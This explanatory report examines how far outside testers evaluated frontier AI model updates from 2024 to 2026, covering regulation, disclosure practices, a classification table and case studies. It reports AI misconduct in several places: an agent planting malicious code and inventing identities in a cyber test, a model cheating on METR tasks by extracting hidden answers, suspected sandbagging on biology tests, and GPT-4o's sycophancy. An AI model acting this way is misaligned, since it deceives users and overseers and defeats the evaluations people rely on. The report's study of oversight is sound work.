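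What the state laws require depends on whether the modification is substantial. A rise from 40% to 60% in an ability that developers regard as dangerous would be hard to call minor. But if the developer's published criteria covered only a model's overall ability, which had barely changed, the developer could claim that no report was due. The AI Office in Brussels would then have a written explanation of why there was no outside test, while Californians might not learn that there hadn't been one.

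With a release in October 2026 instead, only the European and Californian rules would apply.

### What authorities have enforced so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies about compliance, and expects these to intensify after August 2026. The public might not know if one of these discussions concerned an update that no outsider tested.

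Some updates may also have longer to comply. According to EUbusiness, providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet their obligations. Because the Commission treats later training by the same provider as part of the same model, the later deadline might also cover a recent update to an older base model. The Commission might well object, since the developer would be using a rule meant for older models to delay duties for a new and perhaps much stronger version.

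California's Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. No penalty for an undisclosed or untested update appears to be public, though an unannounced investigation could be under way. New York and Illinois can't yet enforce their laws, which take effect in January 2027. Illinois's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

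## How to find out which updates outsiders tested

None of these laws requires anyone to publish a list of the updates that outsiders tested, so a reader has to work it out from documents that developers and testers publish separately. It is best to start with the developer's system card, including any later additions, then look for the update on the testers' own pages and compare dates and version names. It is safer to classify the update only after checking all these sources, because a missing entry in any one of them can easily mislead.

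### The system card and its later additions

Developers usually report an outside test under the risk it concerns. The table of contents in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card lists CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular under cybersecurity, and CAISI again under biology. Anthropic includes red teaming with CAISI, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model, among the biological tests of Claude Opus 4.6. These cards can run to about 200 pages, so searching for the testers' names is quickest. It helps to search for their old names too, such as US AISI for CAISI and Pattern Labs for Irregular.

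Developers also change cards after publishing them. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, and its change log begins six days later. On 22 September OpenAI added an appendix about two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and a week later it added another about always-on agents that run on Astra. A reader looking only for a separate GPT-6 Sol card might wrongly conclude that OpenAI had published nothing about that model. Anthropic added a section on one evaluation to the Claude Opus 4.5 card and replaced a chart in it. It therefore helps to record the date of the version you read.

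Google spreads its safety claims for a single model over several documents. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* lists three for Gemini 3 Pro: a model card, a separate safety report and a supplement on methods. An update may not have its own safety report. In April 2025 a Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". Google has since released new versions quickly. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. Each date is when Google published or last updated the card, so it can be later than the release.

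### The testers' own pages

METR has the most convenient page, which lists 15 reports on particular models from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve are labeled "Partnership", and the other three, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, are labeled "No company involvement".

However, this list alone gives a misleading picture of outside testing in the winter and spring of 2026. It has no entries between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. In that time Anthropic released Opus 4.6, which CAISI tested, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which CAISI, UK AISI and Irregular tested. METR did a different kind of work during this period. In March it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, and two weeks later it published a test of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. It published its first Frontier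 Risk Report in May.

The list doesn't even include every model METR has evaluated. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) mentions evaluations of Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and Grok 4, and METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) adds Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. None of these has an entry. METR has also published time horizons for several models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, without writing reports on them. The list has no models from Google or xAI, although METR has evaluated models from both.

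UK AISI publishes its results for particular models among its research posts, and releases some of its work only in summary. It has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of the trends across them. The report helps show how fast abilities are growing, but is of little use for finding out whether the institute tested a particular update. CAISI doesn't publish all its evaluations either.

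Incident reports can also show that a test took place. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes a UK AISI incident report that recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In one run, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. Readers who searched only for a "Mythos 5 evaluation" could have missed that the institute had tested the model.

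### Dates and version names

The date of a tester's report is often not the date of the test, so a report published after a model's release may describe a test done before it. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had both solved its hardest simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). OpenAI had released that model two weeks earlier, on 17 November, but said the institute had tested a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*.

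When METR publishes its report on the day a model is released, as it did for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 5.5, it must have had the model beforehand. A later report doesn't show whether METR had early access. METR's report on the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet is dated 30 October 2024, four months after that model's release and about a week after Anthropic replaced it with the upgraded version. METR added "(original)" to the title, which a reader could easily overlook.

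The next step is to look for the words that identify the version. They range from "early snapshot" through "near-final model" and "final launch candidate" to "final checkpoint", and only the last clearly means the version that the public got. A launch candidate is a version that the developer means to release but may still change. Preview versions need particular care because the public may already have an earlier one. Google told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside evaluators had tested the 6 May preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro (05-06) before deployment. But an earlier preview was already public by 9 April, when Fortune (2025) was asking Google why the model had come out without a model card.

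Two names can also refer to one model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two as the same model with different levels of safeguards, and the 5 and 5.2 pairs work the same way. An outside test of Mythos should therefore also give a fair idea of Fable's underlying capabilities, but it won't show whether Fable's safeguards work.

### Five classes

With the documents side by side, an update fits into one of five classes:

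- *Released version*: an outsider tested the version that the public received, before its release.
- *Earlier checkpoint*: an outsider tested the model before release, but in a version that the developer may have changed afterwards.
- *After release only*: an outsider tested the model, but only once the public had it.
- *Claimed, no details*: the developer reports outside testing without naming the testers.
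- *None found*: the documents contain no sign of an outside test.

The fourth class takes precedence if nobody can confirm the claim. For example, xAI states in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) that third-party evaluators had an early snapshot, tried to get past its refusals and looked for deceptive behaviour. That would point to "earlier checkpoint", but xAI names no evaluator and gives none of their results, so a reader has nobody to ask about the quality of the tests. Similarly, the AI Agent Index notes that Google refers to "external raters" who try to find faults in the Gemini app, but these could be specialists or hired staff working through a checklist.

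"None found" is the class most open to misuse, because the update may be untested, the test may be confidential, or the evidence may be somewhere nobody looked. A developer's refusal to give a tester access is better evidence, but only about that tester. UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Anthropic declined to give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release. On 25 September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had turned the institute down for the second time in a month. The second refusal was probably for Opus 5.5, which had come out three days before the report. METR published a report on Opus 5.5 the day it came out, so a refusal to one tester doesn't mean that no outsider tested the model.

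### The record from June 2024 to November 2026

The table applies the five classes to releases from five developers. A question mark means the sources in the last column leave the version or timing uncertain, and the class shown is the more likely one. If a tester clearly worked before release but the version is uncertain, the more likely version is an earlier checkpoint, because testers often get one. "Open" means testers' pages and press reports don't settle the class, so it depends on what the developer's card contains about outside testing. A release counts as an update or a new model according to the developer's description, or the version number if there is no description.

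Some of the evidence is second-hand. A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quotes Anthropic's card for the first model in the table, and the Longterm Wiki summarises the American and British institutes' joint report on the second. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports that Apollo Research took part in testing Anthropic's flagship model of mid-2025. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of OpenAI's card by the commentator thezvi, lists the four outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra. *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2* (Moise, 2026) reports that external evaluators took part in testing the newest Anthropic models before release, but doesn't name them. The GPT-5.5 entry also draws on Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), which reports that UK AISI could not verify the final configuration of the model's safeguards.

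| Release | Date | Kind | Named testers | Class | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | | | | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | New model | UK AISI, METR | Earlier checkpoint | *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Oct 2024 | Update, same name | US AISI, UK AISI | Earlier checkpoint? | Longterm Wiki |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | New model | Apollo Research, METR | Earlier checkpoint? | Future of Life Institute; METR |
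| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | Update | METR | After release only? | METR |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sep 2025 | Update | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Earlier checkpoint | Future of Life Institute |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Update | CAISI | Earlier checkpoint? | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Update | | Open | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Jun 2026 | New model | UK AISI | Earlier checkpoint? | Ticong |
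| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | Update | UK AISI | Earlier checkpoint? | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Sep 2026 | Update | None; UK AISI refused | None found? | Ticong |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sep 2026 | Update | METR | Earlier checkpoint? | METR; Anthropic |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Sep 2026 | Update | | Open | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Nov 2026 | Update | Not named | Claimed, no details? | Moise |
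| **OpenAI** | | | | | |
| o1-preview | Sep 2024 | New model | METR | Earlier checkpoint? | METR |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | Update | METR, Apollo Research | Earlier checkpoint? | METR |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | New model | METR | Earlier checkpoint? | METR |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | Update | None | None found | Fortune |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | New model | US AISI, UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs | Released version? | Future of Life Institute |
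| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | New model | CAISI, UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and four others | Released version? | Future of Life Institute |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | Update | METR | Earlier checkpoint? | METR |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Update | CAISI, UK AISI, Irregular | Earlier checkpoint? | OpenAI; Transformer |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jun 2026 | Update | METR | Released version | METR |
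| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | New model | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Gray Swan | Earlier checkpoint? | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Sep 2026 | New models | | Open | OpenAI |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | Update | UK AISI, SecureBio, Sequitur Research, Irregular | Earlier checkpoint | thezvi; TRT Haber |
| **Google** | | | | | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Update | Not named; METR tested a preview | Claimed, no details | Future of Life Institute; METR |
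| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | New model | Not named | Claimed, no details | thezvi |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | Update | | Open | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sep 2026 | Update | | Open | Google DeepMind |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Oct 2026 (card) | New model | | Open | Google DeepMind |
| **xAI** | | | | | |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | New model | Not named; METR also tested it | Claimed, no details | Future of Life Institute; METR |
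| Grok 4.20 | Apr 2026 (card) | Update | Not named | Claimed, no details | xAI |
| **Meta** | | | | | |
| Llama 4 | Apr 2025 | New model | None | None found | Future of Life Institute |
| Muse Spark | Apr 2026 | New model | | Open | Samadi |

GPT-5.6 Sol is the most certain entry under "released version", because METR states that it had the final checkpoint. The entries for o3 and GPT-5 are based on OpenAI's statement that testers received both early checkpoints and final launch candidates. OpenAI doesn't specify which tester had which version, so some may have tested only an early one. Meta's Muse Spark should be easy to classify, since Samadi describes its documents as more explicit about external evaluations than earlier industry documents.

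### Counts by developer, and their limits

| Developer | Released version | Earlier checkpoint | After release only | Claimed, no details | None found | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Google | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 3 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Named outsiders tested 18 of the 27 classified releases before the public got them, and all 18 came from Anthropic or OpenAI. The share across all updates is probably lower than two-thirds, because the table mostly has flagship models and releases that attracted some attention. It leaves out many smaller releases, such as most of Google's Flash models, and outsiders probably test those least.

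Anthropic and OpenAI name their testers and Google does not, so the counts also don't show that the two companies use more outside testing than Google. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's unnamed evaluators covered cyber-attacks, autonomous systems, societal risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They worked with the model's safety filters switched off and chose their own methods. Their testing might have been more thorough than some in the "earlier checkpoint" column. Naming testers is still useful because, as thezvi argued about Gemini 3 Pro, they can then at least confirm the basic facts that a developer reports, and that nothing they found alarmed them.

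Releases in the same class can have received very different amounts of testing, though each counts once. Nine outside groups tested GPT-5 on subjects from laboratory biology to prompt injection, while the evidence for Opus 4.6 is one CAISI exercise in biology. The classes also don't show whether the testers agreed. For GPT-6.2 Astra, thezvi reports that OpenAI's own biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research found large improvements, and SecureBio found gains on some measures and losses on others. In cybersecurity, UK AISI put the new model at the frontier, while Irregular found no improvement over the old one. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the biology tests and deliberately underperformed. If that is right, neither OpenAI's low scores nor the outsiders' mixed ones reliably measure the model's ability.

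Much of the evidence for these classes comes from the developers. If a company left an unwelcome outside test out of its card, the release would probably be classed as "none found", unless the tester was free to publish.

### Who controls what testers publish

The contract terms that OpenAI has released give it approval over confidential results. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that this review was for confidential information and trade secrets, not for approving conclusions about safety. METR reports that the review changed no conclusions, and it considers such reviews reasonable. It was also free to publish anything based only on public information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public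 information, so METR warns the public not to rely on its evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a similar note.

That right matters more when a conclusion relies heavily on private information, as METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol did. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and METR considered neither figure robust. METR judged that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it privately. If those scores had pointed to a serious danger, OpenAI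 could have stopped METR from publishing that conclusion. There is no sign that OpenAI has ever done this, but if a developer did, the public might never find out.

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked companies which publication arrangements applied to their outside evaluators. The options ranged from publishing after release without the company's approval to keeping the findings internal. For o3, OpenAI answered that evaluators could publish without its approval if they ran their tests independently on the released model. OpenAI makes the final decision on what goes into its system cards, but it shows testers any summary of their work before publishing it.

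The other answers vary a lot, and some are hard to interpret. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, answered that it had commissioned outside tests, but explained that it "intended" to share its model with organisations it preferred not to name. It also chose four publication arrangements, including both publication without approval and publication after review. xAI answered that it had commissioned no outside tests before release.

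Some of this had changed by the time of the institute's later comparison of the companies. xAI now reported outside testing of Grok 4, again without naming the testers, and let evaluators publish after a company review that could remove passages. Anthropic's terms for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were similar. Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, named one tester, an academy under China's industry ministry, and let evaluators publish after release without approval. Google's staff took the evaluators' analyses and raw data, but rated the severity of the harm and wrote the reports themselves. The institute found no mention of outside evaluators for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba. All the survey answers are the companies' own accounts.

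Under terms like OpenAI's, testers have the most freedom to write about a model once it is public, when their findings can no longer influence the release. The developer can hold back the results of earlier tests, which might delay an update or change its safeguards. So "none found" is weaker evidence that no outside tests took place when testers need the company's approval to publish pre-release findings than when they can publish whatever they like.

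## Updates released without outside testing

Between 25 March and 25 April 2025, Google and OpenAI made three releases that no outsider is known to have tested beforehand. One was a routine update to GPT-4o, which had been in ChatGPT since May 2024. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. The other two, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were stronger models released without a system card. These cases are old but unusually well documented, because OpenAI explained its mistake at length and journalists and members of parliament kept pressing Google for answers.

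### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times in its first year, mainly to change its personality and make it more helpful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the further training behind such an update. OpenAI scores the model's answers with "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and reinforces the answers that score well. The finished model's behaviour depends on which signals OpenAI uses and how heavily it weights each one.

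The update OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this behaviour could be a safety problem for people who were struggling with their mental health or relied on the model emotionally.

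OpenAI's account mentions only its own tests. Results from automated tests, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions, people seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, but also covered some high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

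Some of the experienced staff who tried the model by hand said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for flattery. OpenAI weighed these few impressions against the update's good results and released it. Its rules did not call for outside testers, because it reserved external red teaming for frontier models and for products that brought new kinds of risk.

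By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew the update had gone wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, it called the release "the wrong call" and admitted that it hadn't announced the update prominently because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle.

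OpenAI then promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results were good. It also started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some models early. None of these changes involved outside evaluators.

An ordinary outside test would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery. The government institutes concentrate on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of control, and there is no reason to think that a more flattering model would have scored differently on a virology exam or a hacking task. Giving the same testers wider access wouldn't have helped, because they would have run the wrong tests. Testers who sent separate requests to the bare model would also have missed the effect of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, which OpenAI found made the flattery worse in some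 cases.

A tester who specialised in behaviour would have had a better chance. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety and misalignment tests on each other's models. In its published findings, OpenAI (2025) listed sycophancy among the areas where the newer GPT-5 had improved, so the companies were at least thinking about the subject. But the models they tested were already public.

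It is also unclear whether OpenAI would have acted on an outsider's warning. Willison (2025), a software developer, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the judgment of people who had tried the model. An outsider's report that GPT-4o had become too agreeable would have been more of the kind of evidence OpenAI had discounted. OpenAI might have taken the report more seriously if the outsider had been free to publish it before the update came out, or if a rule had already made such a finding a reason to stop the release. OpenAI has since adopted such a rule, but its own staff decide when it applies.

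### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, ten days before the GPT-4o update. It was better than GPT-4o, particularly at programming. OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. At first the model was available only through OpenAI's interface for developers, who build it into their own products.

Nobody outside OpenAI is known to have tested GPT-4.1 before its release, but the evidence for this is weak because the model had no system card in which OpenAI could have named a tester.

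TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson saying that GPT-4.1 "is not a frontier model" and so would have no separate system card. According to *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*, OpenAI later added that the model introduced no new kinds of input or output, such as sound, and no new ways of interacting with it. OpenAI also said that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model.

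OpenAI was in effect using o3 as its reference model, and the argument is fairly good in this case. OpenAI released o3 in the same month, after five outside groups had tested it. If GPT-4.1 was clearly weaker than o3 at biology and hacking, a separate outside test of those abilities would probably have added little. But OpenAI published no system card that would let readers compare the two models' dangerous abilities, and benchmarks for general ability are only a rough substitute.

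As with Opus 5, though, a comparison of capabilities doesn't show how well the model resists misuse. The security firm SplxAI later tested this, running GPT-4.1 with the system prompt it had used for GPT-4o, a modified version of that prompt, and a new one written to OpenAI's instructions. CyberScoop reported that the new prompt gave better results but took four to five hours to get right. SplxAI warned that a company without security specialists would probably keep its old prompt and take on new weaknesses with the new model. Given this work, GPT-4.1 is better classed as "after release only" than as "none found".

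More results were public by the time GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT in May. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic test of whether a model resists attempts to get around its rules. That was worse than o3 and even GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model. GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people, so the weakness may matter less in ordinary use than the StrongReject score suggests.

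An outside test before release could have found all this. SplxAI needed no secret information and apparently only hours of work, and any evaluator can run StrongReject, an academic benchmark. Developers who built products on GPT-4.1 in its first weeks would have benefited most, because they had to decide whether their old prompts were still safe. Calling GPT-4.1 "not a frontier model" was a reasonable ground for skipping expensive tests of dangerous abilities, but a poor one for publishing no safety results at release.

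### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, describing it as the next iteration in the Gemini 2.0 series. Google also claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", which makes this the most capable of the three releases and the hardest to excuse as minor.

Google tested the model internally before releasing it. A spokesperson said on 2 April that the tests included "assurance evaluations", which staff from outside the development team carry out (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). When Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, the spokesperson didn't answer, although Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute.

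In August, Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI, but only after the model's release on 25 March. Google had also shared it with Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, but did not say when. In its technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google says that its outside safety testing concentrated on the preview of 6 May, which came out six weeks after the first release, and did not cover the final version.

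In April Google said it had not published a safety report for the model because the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini, said the company wanted to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, and would publish the report when the model was ready for full release. She said Google had already run its safety tests. A limited trial can be a sensible way to find faults, but a few days earlier Google had opened the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, any of whom could have tried to misuse it.

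Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, suspected that Google hadn't finished its safety tests when it released the model. He told Fortune that Google might instead have finished them but adopted a new policy of withholding the results until the model was available to everyone. Google's own statements fit the second explanation better, but no outsider could check them.

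The first card appeared 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April, when the public had been using the model for about a month, Google replaced the card with a longer one that contained the results of its tests for dangerous abilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed Google's alert threshold for helping with major cyber-attacks. Google sets its alert thresholds well below its "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The model hadn't reached the critical level for cyber-attacks, which Google defines as cutting the cost of major attacks to about a tenth, but Google thought that a revision in the next few months might.

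The alert thresholds also determine how much Google retests. If a model stays below a threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round of tests will reach the critical level. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), in the version of 9 May, shows how this worked for the update released three days earlier. Google relied on the March results for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, AI research and deception. It retested only cyber, where the model had passed the threshold, and repeated only some of those tests. The update solved 22 of the 48 tasks in Google's broadest cyber benchmark, one more than the March version. This was a sensible way to ration tests, and the table in the card shows which ones Google skipped. But it assumes that abilities grow fairly steadily, and Google could have missed a jump in biology between two rounds.

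In an open letter on 29 August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments it made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter, *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now has 63 names. The signatories argued that calling a public model "experimental" didn't release Google from its obligations. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for its safety reports, and name the agencies and independent testers involved in each release, with the dates of their work.

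Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. A spokesperson said that Google's models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). That was true, but someone who read only this statement would probably assume that the institute had tested the model before release.

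Whether Google broke its word depends on the commitment. The companies promised in Seoul to assess risks before deployment, but to involve independent evaluators only "as appropriate", so giving UK AISI the model late may not have been a breach. The companies promised to report publicly on a model's capabilities, but set no deadline. They also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders, including governments, were involved in the assessment. Google didn't do this when journalists asked in April, and it is difficult to see what reading of the promise would allow that. The British government avoided taking a position. When asked in July whether Google had complied, Feryal Clark answered for the technology department that ministers expected all signatories to stand by their agreements, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

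An earlier outside test probably wouldn't have stopped the release, since the outsiders who tested the May preview mostly agreed with Google. Like Google's own team, they found a marked improvement over Gemini 1.5 Pro in cybersecurity. Specialists posing as people planning a chemical or biological attack got accurate and sometimes detailed answers, but the steps were too general to act on. Another group reached a similar conclusion about radiological and nuclear weapons. Outsiders also tested for harm to democracy and for radicalisation, which Google's internal tests did not cover in the same way.

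Earlier access would mainly have let UK AISI learn of the cyber result and check Google's judgement that the model was still short of the critical level before hundreds of millions of people could use it. Instead, everyone outside the company had to trust that judgement for a month without knowing that an alert threshold was involved.

### Releases in 2026

An equally clear case from 2026 is harder to find. The closest is Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic declined to give to UK AISI before release. For many smaller updates, it is unclear from public records whether anyone outside the developer tested them.

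OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list a change to the tone and style of GPT-5.2 Instant on 10 February 2026 and the launch of GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT on 5 March. GPT-5.4 combined the programming ability of GPT-5.3-Codex with improvements in reasoning and in working with other software. The notes can't show whether either update was released without outside testing, because OpenAI normally reports outside tests in its system cards.

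OpenAI calls GPT-5.4 a frontier model, so it couldn't use the excuse it gave for GPT-4.1, that the model wasn't frontier. Under the procedure OpenAI described after the GPT-4o episode, frontier models get both internal and external red teaming. If it still follows that procedure, outsiders probably tried GPT-5.4 in some form. A change of tone in an existing model, the kind of change that went wrong in April 2025, would not have qualified for external red teaming. The sycophancy tests OpenAI promised then would probably protect better against a repeat than testing by a government institute.

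Google DeepMind also leaves itself room for judgement. In version 3.1 of its safety framework, published in April 2026, it says it will involve external parties "where required or appropriate".

The British government could clarify some of these cases but has chosen not to. In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, as it reportedly had Google's Gemini 3. The minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on which models it is testing or has access to, because of "commercial and security sensitivities". He added that the institute aims to publish results where it can. Four months earlier, the lawmakers had asked Google to publish much the same information for every release.

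## The 2024 joint test of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

On 19 November 2024 the British and American institutes published a long technical report on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released on 22 October under the same name as its June model. They were much more open about this update than the British government has since been, and the report is probably still the fullest public account of an outside test of an update. Its scores are two years old and don't show what models can do now, but it has enough detail to show how well outsiders could tell the new version from the old one.

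The change was large by Anthropic's own measurements. Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*, released with the October version, describes a new ability to operate a computer by interpreting screenshots, moving the cursor and typing. The October version fixed 49.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, up from 33.4% for the June version. It also refused fewer toxic requests (89.2%, down from 96.4%) and fewer harmless ones (5.3%, down from 11.0%).

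UK AISI tested a near-final copy of the June version and shared its results with the American institute, according to the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. In October both institutes tested the upgraded model. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reports that this was the first time they had shared results from parallel testing.

### How the institutes divided the work

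US AISI and UK AISI each ran their own tests and worked together on methods and interpretation. US AISI mostly used public benchmarks, while UK AISI relied more on tasks it had developed privately.

| Area | US AISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 questions from LAB-Bench | Results not published |
| Cyber | 40 Cybench challenges, 10 attempts each | 47 challenges, 32 of them private, 10 attempts each |
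| Software and AI development | 9 MLAgentBench tasks, 5 attempts each | 14 families of tasks, usually 10 attempts per task |
| Safeguards | Public set of harmful requests | Public and private sets of harmful requests |

Staff first ran trial versions on a separate set of practice tasks and checked the results for faults that might be holding the model back. They fixed these before running the full tests. They said they did all this in a limited period of access but did not give its length.

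In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers' software sent it the task, a list of tools and a record of the steps so far. The model replied with its reasoning and a proposed action, such as a shell command. The software carried out the action in an isolated environment, added the result to the record and prompted the model for the next step. This continued until the model finished or reached a limit.

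The institutes compared the new model with three reference models: the June version and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. They had tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude versions, so the OpenAI models may have scored lower than they could have. The institutes accepted this because they did not want to miss a real jump in the new model's abilities, but the uneven tuning makes small gaps between the companies' models unreliable. The comparison between the two Claude versions should be less affected.

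The testers expressed uncertainty as a standard error, calculated from how much a model's scores varied between tasks. This mainly reflects how much the average might have changed with a different selection of tasks, which can be a lot when there are only nine or 14.

### Biology and cyber tests

LAB-Bench is a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. US AISI used five of its eight categories: DNA and protein sequences (600 questions), molecular cloning (33), laboratory protocols (108), and figures (181) and tables (244) from research papers. For the sequence and cloning questions, it gave the models a Python interpreter loaded with standard biology software, because the human experts who set the baseline had also used tools. The models had to answer every question but the experts did not, so US AISI gave the experts the score of a random guess for each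 question they skipped.

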